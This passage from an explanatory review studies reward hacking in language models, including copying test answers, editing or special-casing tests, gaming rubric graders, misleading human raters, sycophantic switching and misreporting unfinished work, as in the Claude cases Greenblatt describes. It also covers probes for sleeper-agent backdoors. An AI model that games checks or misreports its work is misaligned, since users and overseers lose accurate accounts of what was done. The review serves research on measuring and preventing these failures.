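In 2026, a software developer on LessWrong proposed a simpler measurement. For each task, the researcher writes two scorers. The gameable one scores what a user would normally check, such as the share of tests passed, while the robust one scores how the model got its result. The gap between the two scores is meant to measure what Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking, the tendency to make work look successful at the expense of other aims.

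The idea came from an everyday task. A developer had a spam filter made of a prompt and a few sample messages, and asked a coding assistant to add new, more varied samples. The assistant instead copied messages from the test set into the prompt. The filter's score went up because the prompt now contained some of the test answers.

In a pilot, the developer gave this request to four models 20 times each. The developer then sent a second message complaining that some of the samples matched the test cases and asking for new ones.

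| Model | Runs with copied test cases | Disclosed the copying | Kept copying after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The developer counted only copied cases, so the pilot did not measure the gap that the post proposes. Measuring it would have required running each new filter on both the old test set and a set of fresh messages. With one task and 20 runs per model, the counts are rough. A model that copies test cases in one run out of eight on average would show no copying in 20 runs about 7% of the time, and the difference between 11 and 15 could easily be due to chance. The pilot never varied the user's ability to check, so we can't tell from the results whether the copying depended on it.

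Some of the copying may have been a misunderstanding. In one disclosure, the model defended a copied test case as a legitimate way to teach by example. An innocent explanation is less plausible where a model announced new samples and then repeated the old ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also received the complaint in the 40 runs where they had copied nothing, and neither disputed it, so a model's agreement that it did something wrong is poor evidence that it did.

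*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks. The tests the agents could see checked each feature on its own, while the hidden tests combined features as a real user would. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000.

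Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the expected answers, which is hard to call an honest mistake. But weaker models had larger gaps, and honest failure would produce that pattern too, since a weak programmer may build features that work separately but fail together.

A task can be designed so that honest mistakes don't raise the score a model could game. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that tests the solution, and let them edit both. A wrong solution can pass only if the model has tampered with the puzzle or the test. For ordinary programming problems, they instead had an AI monitor look for signs of cheating, such as answers copied from the visible tests.

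Reading the work may also be the better method for the robust scorer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in code and found that an AI judge did very well on clear-cut cases and that hidden tests added little. Judging prose this way is riskier, since Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups often fooled AI reviewers.

### The case for innocent mistakes

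Greenblatt concedes that many of the failures he describes could be innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making. They occurred mainly on work near the limit of what the models could do, where errors are expected. Honest checking could also explain why the errors look convincing, because a model that proofreads its work removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the ones a reviewer is also likely to miss.

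A commenter on LessWrong argued that honest incompetence might be the more serious danger when people hand over AI safety research to models. People notice when a model isn't trying, because it also cuts corners on easy tasks, but they may miss a well-behaved model's wrong solutions to hard problems if those solutions convince everyone, including the model.

The honest-error explanation makes predictions that the six steps can test. On items the model knows, telling it that the rater has no answer key should make no difference. Extra time and better tools should reduce errors equally in both versions, and the model should have made similar mistakes before it was trained on raters' judgements. A small experiment that finds no difference between the versions would be weak support for honest error. With an error rate of 12%, it takes about 2,000 items in each version to confine the gap to within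 2 percentage points of zero, or somewhat fewer with a paired analysis.

Honest errors should also make work look worse about as often as better. A careless but honest assistant would sometimes report that a finished task was incomplete, or doubt a correct result. Greenblatt almost never saw Claude volunteer doubts about the quality of its own work, which counts against honest error as the explanation. But he did not keep a systematic record, and a user is more likely to remember a false claim of success than an unnecessary apology.

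## What happens when people rate the answers

If training on approval teaches a model to persuade people who can't check its answers, those people should accept more of its wrong answers after training than before. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. For each reading question, they kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

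The researchers first trained both models to imitate correct or human-written answers and used these versions as the baseline. They then applied RLHF. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to match the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about such texts. The general one was trained to match the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. For programs, the reward came from two tests.

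Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had 3 minutes per answer. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. They had 10 minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

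| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The readers in the first column ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. If right and wrong answers were about equally common, they must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, which is the condition under which reward favours wrong answers.

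Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. A few gullible raters didn't cause it either, since between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the training, depending on the case. The size of the effect is less certain. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on items that both versions of the model got wrong. This left roughly 100 wrong answers per comparison, so the standard error of each increase is about 7 percentage points. The result for programs also comes from only ten people, and a test of whether their error rates rose gave a p-value of 0.049.

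The raters' comments suggest how training changed the arguments. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it could start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. The trained model defended the same option throughout. In an answer about open-access journals, it made up figures for national research spending, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

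### Programs that pass the tests people write

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they looked at how people check code. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They counted as simplest the tests that the untrained model's programs passed most often. These rewards correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. Human judgements correlated with true correctness at 0.49.

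After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program would crash on some queues, and the rater noticed this from a single line of code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests the rater wrote.

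A worse program could also look better to the rater. On another problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained model's only 32.6%. The rater could read the earlier model's program and saw that it missed a condition. The trained model's program had such tangled logic that the rater gave up reading it and instead wrote three tests, all of which the program passed.

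The trained model's programs tended to be right on the small, simple inputs that people try and wrong on others. Because a program gives an answer for every possible input, the difference between checked and unchecked answers appears here within a single program. The model can produce this difference just by writing code that handles easy cases, without switching between honesty and persuasion.

The reward in this experiment didn't depend on the harder inputs, so a fully correct program would have received the same 1 as a program that failed on them. The case therefore resembles one in which a developer leaves uncheckable questions out of training, except that here simple inputs are also easier to get right, which gives a weak model an easier way to get the same reward. The model also can't have learned to write tangled code as a tactic against readers, because no person rated a program during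 training and the two tests didn't measure readability. "Mislead" describes the effect on the raters, who had to fall back on the kind of check that the model had learned to pass.

In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, which for programs meant passing every test. Raters then judged a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. On the reading questions, the explanations became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many raters chose "unsure". Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't account for the persuasion, most of which depended on a reward that wrong answers could earn.

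### Whether the models knew better

Raters' mistakes can show that an answer is convincing, but not whether the model represented it as true. One way to test this is with a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built one for "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. It separated the flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing.

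Wen and colleagues made this probe more powerful, searched over many settings and kept the best result. It still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained themselves.

The probe may have failed because the model did not represent its programs as wrong, which would have left nothing to detect. Or the probe may have learned to recognise something specific to planted misbehaviour, such as the effect of the trigger. We can't tell which, because the researchers never established which problems the model could solve. Bottman and Oblomkov's small models, by contrast, still represented the truth about their logic problems after they had stopped reporting it. The probe's failure is good evidence that success against planted deception doesn't carry over to errors that arise in training, but it is poor evidence about honesty.

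The study also lacks a matched set of questions that the raters could check. Even before RLHF, they misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers. The results therefore don't show whether the reading model would have answered truthfully if the raters had been better able to check its answers, as a conditional policy would.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their training as ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. Both reward models for the reading questions received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The code also cut the text given to the model being trained to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened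 texts, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer.

When neither the model nor the evaluator scoring it can know the answer, the model can learn little except how to sound right. The critics noticed that the published starting model chose option B 88.5% of the time. When they repeated the training with the original code, the resulting models gave the same letter almost every time and wrote an argument for it.

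They then repaired the experiment for the general reward model by giving both the model and its evaluator the whole story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they used the new model and prompts but cut the text as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the training reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. This is hard to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed.

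Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They withheld the story to imitate a rater with no time to check a long article. They also pointed out that shortening inputs is common in popular training software and among companies with less computing power. They stand by the word "unintended" because they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for deception, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

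The reply defends the experiment as a study of weak evaluators, but that reading narrows the experiment's scope. An evaluator without the story can't check any of the questions. In the made-up example with 100 questions, persuasion everywhere was a poor policy because the rater could check 70 of them. In the original reading experiment that number was close to zero, so training gave the model no reward for being truthful anywhere and no reason to learn to be truthful only where the rater could check. The cuts also make it unlikely that the model had the right answers and withheld them. For most training questions, it presented an answer as if the passage supported it, and the format gave it no way to say that the passage didn't settle the question.

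Chandna and colleagues did not recruit human raters for the repaired run, so they measured how often the model was right but not how convincing it was when wrong. A model that gets 72% of questions right could still mislead people more effectively about the other 28%. They also gave the story to the model and the evaluator at the same time, so the improvement may have come from either change or both.

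The critics' objections are weaker for the programming experiment. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect, and they did not rerun that experiment.

### Claims about a product the customer can't inspect

Researchers can more easily tell what a model knew if they put the answer in the prompt. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for its truth.

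A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and wants a particular feature. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of their features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, or 3,600 cases, in which the cheapest product's list showed the requested feature as present, absent or not specified. An AI judge recorded whether the assistant claimed that this product had the feature. The table gives the share of answers that made this claim, before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction.

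| The assistant's information | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Ignorance is a poor explanation for the bottom row. The prompt stated that the product lacked the feature, and before RLHF the same models seldom claimed otherwise. The researchers also asked each model a multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability of its answer as a belief. They then calculated

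Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about it.

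When the feature was present (top row), RLHF made the assistant more truthful, because the truth was also what the customer wanted to hear. An auditor who sampled only those cases would have concluded that the training improved honesty.

Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF increased false claims more when the information was missing than when it was unfavourable. For Llama-3-8B, false claims rose by 64 points when the information was missing and 56 points when it was unfavourable. The difference was significant in a test that compares odds, but it is small beside either increase. The ranking also depends on the measure, because false claims became about four times as common when the information was missing and nearly six times as common when it was unfavourable.

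"Not specified" refers to what the assistant knew. The experiment varied what the assistant knew and how convenient the truth was, but the customer couldn't check the feature in any of the three conditions. The natural comparison would have been a false claim about the price, which the customer could see.

Liang and colleagues also counted cases of *paltering*, in which a speaker misleads with statements that are literally true, for instance by describing a fund's strong past returns and omitting its high risks. After training, paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, and its estimated harm to the customer's choice nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of benefit. These figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because people who labelled such answers agreed only slightly better than chance. If the figures are roughly right, a test that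 marks each statement true or false will miss part of the effect of training on approval.

### Questions with and without a right answer

A more direct approach would be to compare the same model on questions people can verify and questions they can't. Research on sycophancy comes close to this. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions with a right answer, such as mathematics problems, and about 3,100 without one, such as everyday moral dilemmas. They recorded each model's own answer, then asked again with a hint favouring a different one, either from the user or from "a Stanford professor", and counted how often the model switched to it.

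All six models gave in markedly more often on the questions without a right answer. We would expect this from a conditional policy, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of questions cover different subjects. A model that adopts the user's view of a moral dilemma also isn't saying anything false, and it may have little reason to resist if it has no settled opinion.

Feng and colleagues' results on the factual questions support this more innocent explanation. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model, hint and prompt, the models switched more often when their first answer had been wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, answering directly, adopted the user's suggestion 5% of the time when its first answer had been right and 13% when it had been wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 25%. All these questions have an answer key, so the difference can't come from whether the answers can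 be checked. It probably reflects the models' confidence, which may also be lower on dilemmas.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate these two influences. For each multiple-choice question they measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

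push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. For example, a push of 2 would overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Two models can therefore give the same weight to a user's opinion and still switch at very different rates.

They applied this to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from models trained only to predict text to the released versions. All of the earliest versions already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person, so training on approval can't have created that tendency. This fits an older result that Yao and colleagues cite. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models agreed with users' stated opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased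 this tendency nor removed it.

The models' tendency to give in to users' objections had a different origin. When a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the earliest versions mostly kept their answer. Every later version dropped it more often than the earliest version it was built from, regardless of how certain it was at first. When the user named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up their answers about as often when they were confident as when they were unsure. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should have changed its answer less often when it was more certain.

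Their result is the best evidence among these studies that later training can make a model abandon an answer it had good grounds for. It doesn't isolate the effect of people's ratings, because the later stages also included learning from example answers. It also doesn't show whether models abandon such answers more often when nobody can check them, because every question had a known answer and no prompt indicated whether the user could look it up.

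### How the studies measure up

The table grades the studies against four requirements of a test that separates persuasion from honest error.

| Study | Answer key | Model knew the answer | Same items, only checkability changed | Earlier model as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Not established | No, the same items but no change in checkability | Yes |
| Chandna and colleagues | Yes | Not established | No, the model's information changed as well | Yes |
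| Liang and colleagues | Yes, the feature table | Yes, where the table listed the feature | No, the facts changed instead | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Only for factual questions | Partly, from its first answers | No, different questions | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from its first answers | No, the suggestion changed instead | Yes |

None of the five meets the third requirement, though the shopping scenarios would need the least work to do so. In half of the cases where the feature is absent, researchers could tell the assistant that the customer will read the full specification before rating the conversation. The product, the price and the assistant's knowledge would stay the same. Training would also have to include both kinds of customer, with ratings that reflect what each could check, because training only with customers who can't check wouldn't teach the assistant the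 difference.

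## What happens when programs and AI graders check the work

None of the experiments with human raters kept the question the same and changed only whether the rater could check the answer. That comparison is easier to make when the evaluator is a program or an AI model, because researchers can change the check and retrain the same model on the same tasks.

An automatic check usually covers only part of an answer. Suppose an assistant writes a function that sorts customer records, along with a note explaining how it works. Unit tests check the function's output on a few inputs, but not on others, and they don't check whether the note is accurate. A rubric grader could confirm that the note mentions duplicate records without being able to verify that the function handles them as described. Adding checks covers more of the answer, but any part that no check covers is uncheckable, even on a task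 that developers call verifiable.

More of the work usually goes unchecked on hard tasks than on easy ones, so an experiment has to change either the checking or the difficulty while holding the other fixed to find out whether weak checking or difficulty makes a model cheat.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that a model can pass only by breaking its instructions. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, where models repair real software projects, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. In one version, they altered a single expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the right answer was 2. In the other, they kept an existing test and added one that required a different result for the same input. They told the models to follow the written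 task over the tests and not to modify the tests.

This design largely rules out innocent mistakes as an explanation for a pass, because an honest error will almost never produce one. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. The models had different tools for the two benchmarks, so project complexity may not explain the whole difference.

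Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or that counted how many times a function had run so that it could return a different result the second time. A few redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

The rates depended on the prompt. With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. With instructions to stop and explain any flawed test, it cheated on 1%. The same change lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from more than 85% to 33%. Under the loosest prompt, the models were supposed to write a function that followed the description and passed all the tests. They couldn't do both, so some of the cheating may have been a guess about which instruction mattered more. That is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's 54% rate on SWE-bench, where the prompt was strict.

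Giving models an honest way to give up also reduced cheating. When models could end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 and o3 apparently cheated partly because, without that option, the set-up sent them back to try again after each failure.

ImpossibleBench gives models tests they can't pass honestly and measures how often they pass by cheating. It doesn't vary checkability or difficulty in a controlled way. It also doesn't measure honest reporting, because a model that changes a test and openly admits it still counts as cheating. Its results do show how complexity can weaken an AI grader. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench.

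### When the honest work gets harder

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty while keeping the check the same. They gave models text versions of familiar games and a simulated file system in which they had planted opportunities to cheat, including a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's source code. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug made the game accept shorter guesses and fill in the missing letters from the secret word. Because the researchers had planted these opportunities themselves, a program could record each use.

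Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played three games ten times at each of five levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, the guesses allowed in Wordle fell from six to two, the disks in the Tower of Hanoi rose from three to seven, and the random moves used to scramble a sliding-tile puzzle rose from 5 to 50. The share of runs with cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. Ten runs give only a rough rate for any one setting, but the same trend appeared across several models and games.

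At every difficulty level, the game program could check whether the player had won, and cheating carried no penalty. Difficulty alone can therefore make models cheat more. If models cheat more on hard-to-check work, the cause may be its difficulty rather than weak checking.

In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues kept Wordle the same but made the solution file progressively harder to find. They began by giving its location in the prompt and ended by encrypting it and hiding it deep among decoys. Cheating fell as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time the prompt gave its location and never otherwise.

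Opening a file whose location is in the prompt is weak evidence of cheating, especially as the standard prompt didn't forbid it. Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open files out of curiosity, but other observations are harder to explain this way. Some models described their actions as an exploit or a cheat, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. In a longer series of Wordle games, a model that had used the solution file once almost always used it again.

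Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, also found more shortcuts on harder problems. Their puzzles describe several trains and state which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checking program only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

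To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and applied the model's answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. The table shows results for GPT-5 Nano, a small model that produced about three-quarters of all the shortcuts. It was tested on 250 puzzles at each level. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Difficulty | Puzzles solved with a general rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved puzzles |
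|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0 | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 37 | about 57% |
| Medium | 12% | 147 | about 67% |
| Hard | 3% | 184 | about 76% |

The model used five times as many shortcuts on hard puzzles as on easy ones, mostly because it failed to find a general rule nearly four times as often. Among the puzzles it failed to solve, the share with a shortcut rose much less, from 57% to 76%. Difficulty may increase cheating mainly by making the honest answer too hard for the model to find.

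More reasoning also produced more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini took none in 1,000 puzzles at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest. It also solved more puzzles without shortcuts at the higher settings.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since models trained without it took none. The comparison is less convincing because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three Olmo models known to have had this training also took no shortcuts. The full-sized GPT-5 took four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

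GPT-5 also sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named individual cars instead of a general property. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encouraged concealment. But the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required format.

### Changing the check and keeping the task

Helff and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence about checking because it changed only the evaluator. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy for answers that worked on the original puzzle and the other for answers that still worked after the renaming.

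The copy rewarded on the original puzzles initially did equally well on both checks. After about 250 steps, its score on the original puzzles kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off. The gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The other copy never developed a noticeable gap. Renaming the trains made it possible to check whether a rule was general, which removed the incentive to list names. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference was large.

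Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made a similar swap on ordinary programming problems and found no such growth. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The experiment trained small code models on 250 short tasks for 400 steps. In half the runs, the model was rewarded when its program passed the task's original tests, about three per task, and in the other half the program had to pass a separate set of about 105. Everything else was the same, so the experiment varied how well the programs could be checked without changing how hard the tasks were.

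The original tests often rewarded programs that failed the larger set. For the main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set on tasks that an earlier audit had marked as poorly tested, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Some of the extra tests were faulty, so a program that failed the larger set wasn't always wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of the main model's disputed programs and judged about 48% to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%.

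Training did not make such programs more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% at the end, a difference that could easily be chance. On new problems, the model trained with the larger test set was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate. Given the data, the gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang then trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence was good for one model, but for the other, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

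The reward helps explain this result. The training method compares eight programs for the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward of 1, so training does not favour the wrong one. It favours wrong programs only when no right program in the group passes, which happened in about 12% of the main model's groups with at least one pass. The untrained models had made the same errors, so training mostly selected mistakes that already existed.

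A single trick works on all the train puzzles, so when listing the trains earns a reward on one puzzle, the model becomes more likely to list them on the next. Zhang's wrong programs, by contrast, passed for reasons particular to each task. On the task that produced the most lasting errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single program to strengthen.

This fits Friedl and colleagues' theorem that a model gains from an evaluator's errors only if it can predict them. But the experiments also used different kinds of model, and the Olmo model was several times larger, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Training length is a less likely explanation, because the shortcuts spread within the number of steps Zhang used.

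Zhang's results offer a low-compute way to find weak checks before training. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share predicted where wrong programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Weak and strong graders

The mistakes AI graders make are more predictable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric-based rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions about medicine and science. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one. The questions and rubrics stayed the same within each subject, so this experiment too varied checkability while holding difficulty constant.

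A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers looked at criteria that the training grader had just begun to count as met, meaning that it had not done so 25 steps earlier. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

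A rate of 65% means that the whole panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the model's apparent new gains.

| | Grader's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

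The researchers measured agreement on answers from the untrained model, where the grader matched the panel on 83% of criteria. Training changes the answers the grader has to grade, and it was increasingly wrong about the new ones. That level of agreement before training therefore may not show that a grader is adequate for training.

A separate medical test called HealthBench showed the same difference. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still improving at the end of training.

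The graders repeatedly gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted passages just because they were on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A model can learn to benefit from such repeated mistakes across many questions. The Olmo model did this with its lists, but Zhang's models could not do it with their accidental passes.

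Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, though two larger Qwen models showed the same rise with the weak medical grader. Their reference is a panel of AI models, which could make the same errors as the graders. They did not establish what the trained model knew, so their results show a gap between apparent and real quality but not whether the model was dishonest.

### Higher scores for worse answers

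A better grader can't enforce what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a named fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. The rubric for the museum exhibit had a similar weakness, because a judge could count the artefacts much more easily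 than verify their history.

The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. We would expect this if adding relevant-sounding material increased the reward and mistakes reduced it only slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, because they didn't train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to errors.

Within a single answer, training improved what the rubric covered and worsened some of what it left out. This looks like a conditional policy, but a habit of including more material could produce the same result without the model recognising which claims the grader can check.

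### Claude's unfinished work

In these experiments, researchers knew where the check was weak. Greenblatt had to find this out for himself in the work he describes in an April 2026 report for Redwood Research. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects with loose specifications, often with one AI agent assigning tasks to others and nobody following along.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The plan also called for ways to interrupt the program, and for tests. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice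 for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

Greenblatt describes several similar cases. One model built a set of reasoning questions that accidentally gave away part of the answer, then showed him a neat sample without comment. It identified the problem as soon as he asked whether it noticed any issues. Another model set up new machines with a script that printed errors, and reported only that the task was done. A third merged several solutions to a problem without clearly flagging that one of them relied on cheating, although it said so immediately when asked. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

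These frank replies suggest that the models often had the information they left out. They aren't proof, because a direct question can lead a model to re-examine its work or to agree with the questioner. In the pilot with the spam filter, no model disputed a false complaint. Greenblatt also recalls a model that took a request to look for issues as a hint that something was wrong, and repeatedly asked where the problem was when there was none.

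Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, though one of his examples comes close. To stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early, he let it exit only after it confirmed, in a fixed sentence, that it had finished a checklist. It sometimes wrote the sentence without finishing the checklist. He says this was clearly a lie, but he doubts that the model was deliberately pursuing a plan.

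Greenblatt attributes most of this behavior, which he calls apparent-success-seeking, to a jumble of motives and rules of thumb that scored well in training, together with motivated reasoning. He doesn't think it reflects a coherent goal or intentional sabotage. Of the mechanisms described earlier, this is closer to a patchwork of habits than to honesty as a means. He guesses that graders rewarded models for skipping parts of a task where failure would be obvious and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. Mahmoud and colleagues' results make this plausible, but Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's training and can't confirm that it happened.

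His tasks were unusually difficult as well as hard to check. He saw the most cheating when a task was very hard and no program could score it cleanly, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed. The report is one user's experience, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical software tasks to see these problems much less often.

### What developers measure

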